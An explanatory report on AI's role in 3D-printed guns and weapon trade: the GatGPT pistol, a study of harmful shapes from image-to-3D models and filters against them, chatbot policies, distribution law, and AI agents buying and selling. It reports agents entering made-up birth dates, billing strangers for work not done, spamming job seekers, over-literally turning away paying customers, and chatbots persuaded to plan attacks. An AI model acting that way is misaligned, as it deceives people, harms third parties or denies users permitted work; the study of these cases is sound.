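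The Russian tabloid site Life.ru retold The Verge's report in *Американец распечатал на 3D-принтере стреляющий пистолет, созданный нейросетью* (2026), but its account describes more human involvement. Wilson's team asked GatGPT for a new design based on an existing one. A person approved the proposal, and the model then helped work out the details. The result was a single-shot pistol with a plastic body and some metal parts.

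Wilson tried to fire the pistol three times in Austin while a reporter from The Verge watched. It misfired the first time. After he checked it, it fired twice, although the last bullet went above the target. The test shows that the design can work, but not that the pistol would last or that another copy would behave the same way.

A firearms historian interviewed by The Verge found that the model seemed to have started drawing a trigger guard and stopped partway, leaving the trigger exposed "for no apparent reason". *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'* (Hawking, 2026) also notes that the grip appeared to be upside down. A trigger guard keeps stray objects from catching the trigger and firing the gun. Pulling the trigger in a test would not reveal the danger of a missing guard, so the WASP could pass its test and still be dangerous to carry.

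### What GatGPT adds to a free download

The important measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with the sources and tools already available. For guns, those sources are very good. The FGC-9, a repeating carbine, has been free to download since 2020. For Reason's *3d printed guns are getting good* (2026), a reporter assembled two printed guns in an afternoon at the workshop of Alexander Holladay, whose company CTRLPEW tests gun designs and publishes video tutorials and step-by-step guides. The reporter had an expert in the room, which most beginners do not, but the designs and guides were already online and people had tested them.

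The WASP is less advanced than those designs. It fires one shot and closely resembles the Liberator of 2013, according to The Verge, as cited by Tom's Hardware. Someone who wanted a working gun and had access to the Gatalog's files would have had little reason to ask GatGPT for one.

The WASP is also poor evidence about beginners, because Wilson has worked on printed guns since 2012 and his team chose the starting design and approved the proposal. Landymore suggests that GatGPT could let someone who "doesn't know a clip from a magazine" design a gun. Justin Wagner of Everytown told The Verge that Wilson wants anyone to be able to own a gun, whether or not they could pass a background check. That may well be his aim, but finding out what GatGPT does for novices would require researchers to compare two groups of them on the same task, one with the model and one with only the internet. The task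 could be to design a harmless mechanism of similar difficulty.

Supporters describe a more capable tool. *GatGPT* (Huffman, 2026) quotes a 15 November post by Dylan Allman, who says that a user types a request and about an hour later has drawings, a parts list and building instructions. Even a complete set of drawings can include an unfinished part, such as a trigger guard, and Allman doesn't mention anyone who has built a gun from these documents and fired it.

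Allman also argues that every American gun law assumes making a gun takes a machine shop and years of skill. That assumption failed well before GatGPT, since a first-time builder finished a Polymer80 kit in 21 minutes. Laws against possessing an unlicensed gun, like Britain's, never depended on that assumption.

GatGPT could matter more to experienced designers. Wilson predicts that constant exchanges between users and the model will speed up the development of new designs. If he is right, people who never use GatGPT would also benefit, because they could download the better files. A model can also answer a beginner's questions at any hour and help someone adapt a design to the parts sold in their country. These uses are plausible, but a demonstration of one pistol would not show them.

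### Turning pictures into shapes

Most people who use AI to make 3D objects have no interest in guns. They use image-to-3D models, which produce a shape from one or more pictures. Training on many existing objects lets these models fill in the sides that the pictures do not show. Artists use the models for games and animation, and hobbyists print the results.

In *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (May 2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues tested six image-to-3D models. Two were commercial services and four were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters and run it without the developer's supervision. The researchers assumed a user who cannot work with design software and owns only ordinary printing equipment.

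The researchers collected 114 pictures in three groups. The first showed objects that are dangerous as printed, such as knuckledusters. The second showed components, including gun receivers, restricted keys and the false fronts that thieves attach to card readers. The third showed things that look like guns, from real firearms to toys. They then made altered versions, with the objects blurred, partly hidden, disguised or shown from other angles, which brought the collection to 1,057 images.

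Two AI models judged each finished shape from several sides, scoring from 1 to 5 how well it kept the features that made the original dangerous. A score of 3 meant the overall shape and proportions were right but fine details, such as where parts fit together, were smoothed over or imprecise. A 4 or 5 meant the dangerous features were clearly there. On the unaltered pictures, the six models averaged between 3.12 and 3.66.

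For each object, those averages use the higher of the two judges' scores, which the researchers chose to avoid missing harmful shapes. If the two scores are averaged instead, the range drops to between 2.86 and 3.36. Five people also scored 240 of the shapes, and their rankings agreed moderately well with the judges'.

The judges were also fairly generous. When the researchers deliberately added visible faults to some objects, the average score fell from 4.68 to 4.37, and then to 3.19 as the faults got worse. The typical output of the six models therefore scored about as well as an object with serious visible defects. Guns and knuckledusters scored higher, near 4, while keys and card-reader parts scored lower because they depend on very precise cuts.

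Poor picture quality was not much of a safeguard. Moderate blurring or noise did not significantly change any model's danger scores. With severe damage, some models produced shapes that no longer matched the picture well but still scored about as high for danger. Liu and colleagues find this alarming, which is fair for a knuckleduster but less clear for a gun part, because a shape that looks generally like a receiver but differs from the one in the picture is unlikely to fit the other parts.

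The commercial services flagged only three requests, or 0.28 per cent. None of the three used an unaltered picture, so the clearest photographs of weapons all went through. The best open-weight model did about as well as the best commercial service, with no statistically significant difference. Better models kept more of the dangerous features, so the scores will probably rise as the technology improves.

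To see what users could already get without AI, the researchers searched for 83 of the objects on three popular sites for printable designs. They found a broadly similar design for 86 per cent and an exact match for 42 per cent. The missing objects were mostly unusual, such as a particular key or a rare gun accessory.

This suggests that image-to-3D models most help someone who wants to copy a specific object that nobody has uploaded, and are less help to someone who wants a common gun frame. The 42 per cent figure probably understates how easy gun files are to find, because the search covered general hobby sites, at least some of which restrict gun files, and left out specialised libraries such as DEFCAD.

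### Fit, strength and correction

A part needs the right shape, but it also has to fit the parts around it and withstand the forces on it, and when a test fails, somebody has to work out what to change. The main results of the image-to-3D study concern only visible shape. The researchers limited the study to objects whose danger comes mostly from their external shape, and did not claim that every output would work.

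The researchers printed ten objects in ordinary plastic on a consumer printer. Printing software automatically repaired flaws in the generated shapes, which removed one step that used to need some skill. However, the models produce shapes with proportions but no real size, so the researchers had to supply the scale.

| Printed object | What the researchers found |
| --- | --- |
| Knuckledusters and spikes | They fitted an adult hand and punctured cardboard |
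| Restricted key | It went fully into the lock but twisted when turned |
| Card-reader front | It accepted a card and had room for electronics; nobody tested it in use |
| Conversion device | Its measurements were close to the real part's; nobody tested it in a gun |
| Handgun replicas | They looked real in dim light |

The plastic copy of the key had the right shape but was too weak to open the lock. A locksmith then cut a metal copy from it, which opened the lock on the first try. Using a locksmith got the researchers past the limits of their printer, but it also meant that someone else saw the key and could have refused the job.

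These ten objects came from the highest-scoring outputs of one commercial service, so they show a model's best results, and a typical output would probably do worse. None of them was a working firearm. A gun has internal parts that a photograph of its outside does not show, and it must survive repeated firing. A model that works only from pictures has no information about either.

GatGPT, which was trained on gun files, may have more of that information. The WASP's two successful shots are some evidence that its parts fitted together and that its body was strong enough to withstand firing them. They don't show how much of the result came from the model rather than from the earlier design and Wilson's team.

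Correction after a failed test is the least documented step. When the WASP misfired, Wilson examined it and fired again. An AI model that never handles the object depends on the user to notice what went wrong and describe it accurately, which is hard for a beginner. An experienced builder could describe the fault far better and would probably get better advice, so skill still affects the result even when the model produces the entire design.

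### What filters can catch

Liu and colleagues also tried three kinds of defence on image-to-3D models: checking the picture before it reaches the model, retraining the model not to make dangerous shapes, and checking the finished shape before the user gets it.

Four existing image filters caught between none and 27 per cent of the dangerous images. Companies built such filters mainly to find things like pornography, which looks nothing like a clean studio photograph of a gun receiver. The researchers then trained their own filter on pictures of weapons and harmless objects. It caught 87 per cent of the dangerous images and wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of harmless lookalikes, such as toy guns and decorative necklaces. When the researchers altered pictures to fool it, the share it caught of gun parts, keys and similar components fell from about 90 to 70 per cent.

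For the second defence, the researchers trained a model to return a plain cube whenever it received a picture of a weapon. At first, this made the model much worse at producing ordinary objects. Further training restored most of the quality, though disguised weapons still got past the defence more often than plain ones. For another kind of model, which builds shapes from small blocks of space, the researchers found no setting that improved safety without spoiling the results for ordinary objects.

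Checks on the finished shape had trouble with harmless objects that resembled weapons. The detector with the best overall results correctly classified only 67 per cent of these objects, while a much simpler statistical method correctly classified 88 per cent.

The researchers then combined the defences. The table gives their results for a model that could be retrained.

| Defences in use | Dangerous shapes still produced | Harmless requests blocked |
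| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture filter | About 30% | About 4% |
| Picture filter and retrained model | Under 5% | About 11% |
| Both, plus a check on the finished shape | Under 1% | About 11% |

Without the retraining, about 6 per cent of dangerous shapes still got through. The full combination performs far better than the commercial services, which flagged 0.28 per cent of requests. But it would also block about 110,000 of every million requests from ordinary customers if those requests resembled the harmless ones in the test. The real number would depend on how many customers make toy guns and film props. A company might reasonably adopt only the first filter, and the researchers suggest making the last check optional once a model has been retrained.

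Companies that offer image-to-3D services have a better chance than printer manufacturers of making such checks work, because they have the original picture as well as the shape, and they run the service on large computers that they can update at any time.

### Company policies and the models outside them

The large chatbot companies rely on written policies as well as filters. OpenAI bans the use of ChatGPT for "weapons development, procurement, or use", according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The company can enforce this because the model runs on its own computers. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, OpenAI cut off an engineer who had connected ChatGPT to a robotic rifle, and the company said it had found the violation itself.

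On 3 December 2026, twenty-one American prosecutors from a group co-chaired by Alvin Bragg of Manhattan wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. They complained that OpenAI's rule does not mention firearms, and asked the companies to block advice on modifying guns illegally, buying them without a background check or building untraceable ones. Everytown had made similar proposals in September. *Now Everytown Is Going After AI Chatbots* (Knighton, 2026) quotes at length from Everytown's white paper, which says chatbots should refuse to give specified types of unsafe information about guns.

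A list of banned subjects would be easier for users to understand than OpenAI's broad phrase. It would also be stricter than the law in most states, which let people make an unserialised gun for themselves. Companies can refuse lawful requests, but those refusals then depend on their own judgement.

That judgement has seemed erratic to some gun businesses. ChatGPT refused to help AmmoLand, a gun news site, write about a discounted rifle on 29 September, five days after it wrote a similar article about ammunition (JPFO, *ChatGPT Refused AmmoLand Gun Deal Post One Day After Everytown’s AI Report*, 2026). In October it refused to write an advertisement for gold-plated pistols for an Ohio gun shop that had used it for such work before (Knighton, *Did OpenAI Change What ChatGPT Will and Won't Do Because of Everytown?*, 2026).

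Both accounts come from gun-rights sites, which suspect that Everytown's paper caused the change. The timing is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI's updated commerce policy, which keeps guns out of its shopping features, has the same date as the first refusal, and a company is unlikely to have written it in a day. Whatever the cause, the refusals did nothing about ghost guns, because a gold-plated pistol comes from a licensed shop, which has to run a background check on the buyer.

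Chatbots have also helped with requests they should have refused. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten of them by posing as 13-year-old boys planning attacks. Eight gave assistance in more than half of their responses, according to LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. The results show that a company's policy is a poor guide to what its chatbot will do. However, the test covered advice on targets and weapons and did not ask for designs, so it does not measure how often a chatbot would help design a gun part.

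None of this binds someone who runs an open-weight model at home. The developer can attach a licence that forbids weapons, but it cannot see what the user asks for and has no account to close. The user can also leave out filters that work on the picture or the finished shape, because they are separate programs. Retraining by the developer is harder to avoid because it changes the model itself, though a skilled user may be able to undo this by training the model again. DeepSeek, one of the companies the prosecutors wrote to, could change its online chatbot without affecting the copies of its models people have already downloaded.

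Defense Distributed built GatGPT to design guns, so asking it to adopt a weapons policy would be pointless. But GatGPT runs on DEFCAD's website, and the organisation behind it is identifiable and has a long record of appearing in court. That gives officials someone to sue, which they would not have with a downloaded file, if a law covers what the organisation does.

### Who distributes a file made for one user

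New Jersey and California wrote their bans with file-sharing sites in mind. GatGPT creates the file for a frame only when a user asks for it, and that user may be the only person who ever sees it.

The company running the model is still the most likely distributor. New Jersey's broad definition includes giving someone a file, even if the file is new and only one person receives it. If a model on a company's computers produces a file for a printable frame and the company's website sends it to an unlicensed person in New Jersey, a prosecutor could argue that the company gave that person the file. The company would probably reply that the user made the file and that it only supplied a tool, like the maker of design software. That reply is more convincing if the user drew most of the shape than if the user typed one sentence.

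A company's knowledge also matters, above all in California, whose ban covers knowing distribution. Wilson advertises a model that generates guns, so he could hardly deny knowing that it does. A company has a much better defence if its general-purpose model's filters miss one picture of a receiver. That defence would be weaker if the company had read the image-to-3D study, knew that its filters missed nearly everything and did nothing, because California's newer provision on facilitating unlawful gunmaking also covers recklessness.

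Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for material other people provide, may protect AI companies less than it protects file-sharing sites, because a model's output comes at least partly from the company's own system. Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI for allegedly aiding violent acts, according to KPRC AM 950's *AI Report* (2026). The case does not involve gun files, but it could influence how courts treat a developer's responsibility for its model's output.

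A company could also argue that its model's output is protected speech, but that would be hard to defend under the Third Circuit's test for when code is speech if the output were a design for a plain frame, produced for one customer.

Federal export law exempts published information but not a file sent privately to one user, so sending a generated frame file abroad would probably need a licence, just as emailing one does.

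| How the user gets a file for a gun frame | Who might count as the distributor | Main difficulty for officials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads it from a website | The site or the person who posted it | Finding a publisher whom a court can reach |
| Asks a gun-design service such as GatGPT | The company that runs the service | Showing that a file made on request is "distributed" |
| Gets it from a general-purpose service | Possibly the company | Showing that the company knew or was reckless |
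| Generates it with an open-weight model at home | Probably nobody | No one hands over a file |

In the last case, the developer has published a model, which cannot program a printer by itself, and the user has made a file without receiving one. If a state extended its ban to every model that can draw guns, the ban would cover many ordinary tools, because a model that can draw a camera bracket from a photograph can often draw a receiver too. The state could instead limit the ban to models built or advertised for guns. California set a similar limit for milling machines, and then had to go to court over a renamed mill.

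Laws on possessing files apply whether or not anyone distributed them. The New South Wales offence can apply whether a blueprint came from a website or a model. Canada's could too, and a saved conversation with a chatbot might give prosecutors there the proof of purpose they need. In New Jersey and California, someone who generates a design for a frame at home and keeps the file has probably broken no law on files, though printing the frame without a licence would be a crime.

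## AI help with buying parts, building and selling, 2025 to 2026

Someone who generates a design for a gun frame at home may leave no trace of it, but they still have to buy the other parts, assemble them and, if they want to make money, find customers. AI agents can now attempt most of this work. Nobody seems to have published a test of agents making or selling weapons, so the best evidence comes from harmless businesses that sold things like snacks and funeral programmes.

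### Finding suppliers and placing orders

In 2025, Anthropic put one of its Claude models in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, lost money, but Anthropic found that it was good at locating suppliers of unusual goods. By the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models were sourcing items reliably and using a web browser to compare suppliers' prices and delivery details. They still could not pay for anything, because Anthropic had withheld a payment interface so that a person would check every purchase.

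Andon Labs, an AI safety startup that also worked on the office shop, gave an agent more freedom in Stockholm, where a Google Gemini model received $21,000 to run a café from mid-April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the model arranged electricity and internet, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited memory, which made it lose track of old orders. This weakness would hardly affect someone buying a few items for one project.

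Ordering from ordinary websites is harder than these examples suggest. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on how ready online shops are for agents, notes that agents complete far fewer tasks on live sites than earlier results suggested. Some failures are the agent's fault, and others happen because a shop does not let agents in or leaves out information they need. In one set of *RealWorldShop* (2026) tests, where shoppers wanted several things at once, a basic model succeeded 49 per cent of the time and a purpose-built agent 76 per cent. Such scores are approximate because many tests use a simulated shopper, which adds variation unrelated to the agent's ability (*EComAgentBench*, 2026).

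An AI agent probably adds little for someone buying gun parts, which are already easy to find online. It saves some time and can look for a substitute when a shop runs out.

The bigger change may come when sellers use agents too, because fewer people will be there to notice a strange order. In Project Deal, another experiment by Anthropic, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that its user had let it buy a gift for itself. A human seller might have asked questions, but the selling agent replied that the deal felt "cosmically correct". In the office shop, Claudius and its supervising agent were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so the supervisor was likely to miss what Claudius missed.

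### Explaining assembly and faults

Beginners who get stuck halfway through a build may have nobody to ask. The most careful test of whether AI can help them comes from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on hands-on tasks that resembled a dual-use procedure. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies normally use to block dangerous requests.

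Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. A later statistical analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and home gunmakers already have plenty of videos.

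AI made a clearer difference to work that novices did entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that bad advice, as well as poor manual skill, had held people back in the laboratory. They reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task and found that, of the 56 people originally counted as requesting the right materials, only 29 had gone on to use the right materials and method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step could have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21 per cent.

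Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, so the trial probably understates how much AI could now help a beginner. However, it would take another trial to show whether better advice leads to more finished work.

AI can already guide people through simpler physical jobs. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), an agent guided 20 people through a repair, and 19 of them got the status lamp to light. The researchers designed the repair so that it could take as few as nine exchanges with the agent. A real fault may have several causes, and some of the 19 might have completed the repair with printed instructions instead.

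AI has made faster progress at programming hardware. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, a four-legged robot and let one team use Claude. On the four tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave the same four tasks to a newer model working almost alone, which finished them in less than ten minutes. The model still could not steer the robot precisely enough to bring back a beach ball, which people had managed with a hand controller. One team on each side is a tiny sample, but a drop from three hours to ten minutes is too large to attribute to chance.

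This matters more for drones and robots, which depend on software, than for guns, which have none. How much AI could help someone build a gun depends on how hard the build is without it. A chatbot can add little to a kit that a beginner can finish in minutes. It could help more with an untested design whose parts do not fit, especially if the user sends photographs, as 60 per cent of the AI group did in the biology trial.

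### Listings, customers and payment

The fullest test of selling is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, a website, email and a browser. The agents chose what to sell, advertised it and dealt with the customers.

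| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Conduct when signing up for services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 | Refused to accept websites' terms of service for a business |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 | Refused to enter a false birth date |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 | Twice entered made-up birth dates |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. Still, Claude sold strangers $698 worth of digital products in three days, such as funeral programmes and permit reports for builders, so an agent can already write an offer, take payment and deliver a digital product. Models have done better with simulated customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending business for a year, the leading model finished with an average of about $15,500.

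All 12 sales in this test came through Google's advertising service, which does not accept advertisements for guns. An agent selling weapons would therefore have to look for buyers on forums, in chat groups or on marketplaces, where somebody might report it.

Agents with fewer rules behaved worse and earned no more. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The seven earned nothing in 72 hours. They were also conspicuous. Email companies blocked messages from the agent that sent the bills, and a recipient complained publicly about the one that sent spam.

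However, an agent could be useful to an illegal seller without making a profit. Timothy Watson sold more than 600 conversion devices without an agent, but even an agent that only answered messages and prepared invoices would have saved him some work. He would still have had to print and post the devices. In Anthropic's shop, people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. At a San Francisco store that Andon Labs opened, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, who are formally employed by Andon Labs, according to Fortune (2026). If a weapons seller used an agent to hire workers, those workers would be witnesses.

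### What attackers have used AI for

Known attackers have used AI for much less than this, mostly to ask questions. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it blew up. Police told reporters that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Fortune, 2025). The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) adds that on the day before he rented the truck, he asked how to acquire and use explosive materials.

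ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025) reported that Sheriff Kevin McMahill said there was "clear evidence" that ChatGPT had helped plan the attack and called this use of AI a "game-changer". OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had provided information already available to the public, according to *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*, an Associated Press story reposted by WebJosh.

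OpenAI's point is fair but incomplete. Anyone can look up Arizona's law on fireworks, and Livelsberger, a Green Beret, had military training that most people lack. But a chatbot can also save a planner a lot of reading by gathering scattered information in one place and answering follow-up questions. Livelsberger is dead, so nobody can ask him whether he would have given up without the chatbot.

AI seems to have mattered less than a human accomplice in the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The bomber, Guy Bartkus, aged 25, died in the attack. The US Department of Justice charged a man in Washington State with sending him large amounts of chemicals used to make explosives. The FBI said that both men had used an AI chat program to help plan the attack, according to a CNBC report collected by the AI Incident Database. According to the complaint, Bartkus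 asked an AI chat application about explosives three days before the man visited him in January 2025. But the man had been buying one of the chemicals online since October 2022 (OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025)), more than two years before that visit and a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Two later cases are harder to judge because a police allegation in one and a news headline in the other do not establish what the AI contributed. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, a 2026 review by the counter-terrorism research centre ICCT, opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police say the teenager "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning". That November, a police raid on a "doomsday prepper" led to the evacuation of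 80 properties, which Talker News covered under the headline *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026).

AI companies also publish threat reports, which cover only the misuse they detect and choose to disclose. Anthropic's report of August 2025 described one criminal who used Claude to steal data and extort at least 17 organisations, and another who used it to develop ransomware to sell to other criminals. Agents can evidently do a large share of a crime that happens entirely on computers, but neither criminal had to make or receive physical goods.

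As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of an AI agent running weapon manufacture or sales from start to finish. A small case could easily have gone unnoticed, because police who find a 3D printer and a box of conversion devices have little reason to ask whether an AI wrote the sales listings.

### What AI companies can see and report

Chatbot conversations leave a written record, and the company that runs the chatbot usually has a copy. Investigators used such records after the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks. Using them to prevent an attack is harder, because someone has to find the dangerous conversation among a huge number of innocent ones and decide to act on it.

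OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others to human reviewers, who can close the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, about eight months before the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, it had banned an account belonging to the attacker. It had considered contacting the police but did not, because it saw no credible or imminent plan. A lower threshold for reporting might have led to a warning in that case, but it would also lead OpenAI to report many more harmless users, such as novelists, worried relatives and people making dark jokes.

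Companies cannot rely on their models to refuse dangerous requests. Undercover federal investigators persuaded four popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to help them plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid, according to *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026).

Monitoring should work better for agents than for chatbots. A reviewer can learn little from a single question about fireworks, but far more from the record of an agent that has drawn a part, ordered supplies and written to buyers. A careful user could divide the work between several companies or run an open-weight model so that no AI company sees all of it, though shops, banks and couriers would still see the orders, payments and deliveries they handle.

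People who know an attacker may notice more than any company does. Bartkus spent a lot of time in online chat rooms, and the Palm Springs police chief, Andy Mills, said that other people in them should have alerted the authorities (FedAgent's *FBI*).

### Tying an agent to a responsible person

An agent that buys and sells needs access to money, which so far a person has had to provide. In April 2026 the American company Meow Technologies began letting agents open and run business bank accounts. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* calls this broader than anything the card networks allow. Mastercard already had a payment programme for agents, PayPal and Google had announced a joint one, and Visa was developing tokens to replace card numbers in purchases that agents make by themselves.

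Meow's safeguards depend on the account holder. The applicant must pass an identity check, and by default an agent cannot move money by itself, according to Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*. In *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, published by Meow's investor Archetype, a user describes watching an agent complete the application up to the verification documents, which a human had to approve. Both companies have a financial interest in Meow. If their descriptions are accurate, investigators can trace the account to a real person, but that person can also turn on transfers and card spending and then stop paying attention.

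In May, Meow's chief executive announced that an agent could set up a company and open its account in a single conversation, and that each agent could have its own company (Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*). This suits someone testing several honest business ideas, but it could also help someone spread purchases across many company names so that no shop sees a pattern. The bank could still connect the companies if the same person had passed the check for each one.

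A strict rule would require every agent's payment to carry a reference to a verified person, which investigators could look up with a court order. The rule would not stop the purchase or prevent the use of stolen identities. Gemini's made-up birth dates suggest that some agents will fill in whatever a form requires, so the check has to compare documents with an outside source instead of relying on what the agent types.

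### Marketplaces, parcels and undercover purchases

Online marketplaces screen listings for banned words and pictures, and they act on complaints. AI makes it easier to pass off a weapon part as a household item, as Watson did, because a model can write any number of plausible descriptions, so screening the words will probably become less useful. Marketplaces would do better to check things that are harder to fake, such as bank details, linked accounts, and groups of customers who all buy the same unusual item.

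Customs officers can open or scan a parcel only if it crosses a border, so they can help stop imported conversion devices but do little about printed ones. An AI agent could produce convincing false paperwork for a parcel more easily than the people behind the forged certificates in the Austrian machine-tool case, but the contents would be the same.

Undercover purchases still work well when an AI agent answers the messages, because a weapons seller still has to deal with strangers. An agent may be easier to fool than a person. Anthropic's employees persuaded Claudius, an AI agent running a shop, that a colleague had been elected the shop's chief executive, and Wall Street Journal reporters found several ways to get free goods from it. An officer might talk such an agent into revealing far more about the business than a nervous human seller would. A defendant who had printed the devices and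 posted the parcels could claim that the agent had acted alone, but this would be hard to believe.

| Control | Who has to notice something | Record for investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring by an AI company | Software, then a reviewer | The conversation, unless the model runs on the user's own computer |
| Identity check | The bank, when someone opens an account | A named person behind the account |
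| Approval of an agent's payments | The account holder, who may be the offender | Payee, amount and date |
| A shop's own judgement | A human seller, if there still is one | The order and delivery address |
| Marketplace screening | Software, a reviewer or a customer | The listing, messages and seller's account |
| Customs inspection | An officer who picks out the parcel | The declared sender and contents, which may be false |
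| Undercover purchase | An officer who finds the seller | Messages, a payment and the weapon itself |

The shop's judgement is the control most at risk from automation, because it depends entirely on a human seller becoming suspicious of an order. Identity checks and payment records work even if nobody is suspicious at the time, but they mostly help after a crime.

### Costs for lawful one-person businesses

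The same records would describe many innocent people. A funeral programme contains a family's names and dates, and a builder's permit report contains a client's address. When a sole trader uses one agent for drawings, orders, customers and accounts, the AI company may hold more information about the business than the tax office does. Reviewers who read these conversations to look for weapons would see all of it. Payment records are much less personal, so it would be reasonable to keep them longer than conversations.

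Some safeguards reduce privacy very little. Meow hides account and routing numbers from the AI model and moves sensitive steps out of the chat to a secure link, according to The Paypers. Both measures protect honest customers from leaks and an AI agent's mistakes, and neither requires anyone to read their messages.

False alarms would hurt small businesses most. If an AI provider suspends a large company's account, the company's staff can still answer the phone and ship orders by hand, but a hobbyist who sells camera brackets through an AI agent could lose the shop, the inbox and the order book at once. Providers could limit the damage by suspending only the suspicious task, explaining why, and having a person hear an appeal within a day or two. This costs money, and a provider that earns a few dollars a month from a customer may find it cheaper to close the account.

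Agents can also be too cautious. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest losses in Andon Labs' test partly because it did little. It requested human help 21 times, and it applied a rule about delivery within 24 hours so literally that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor whom it could have served in time.
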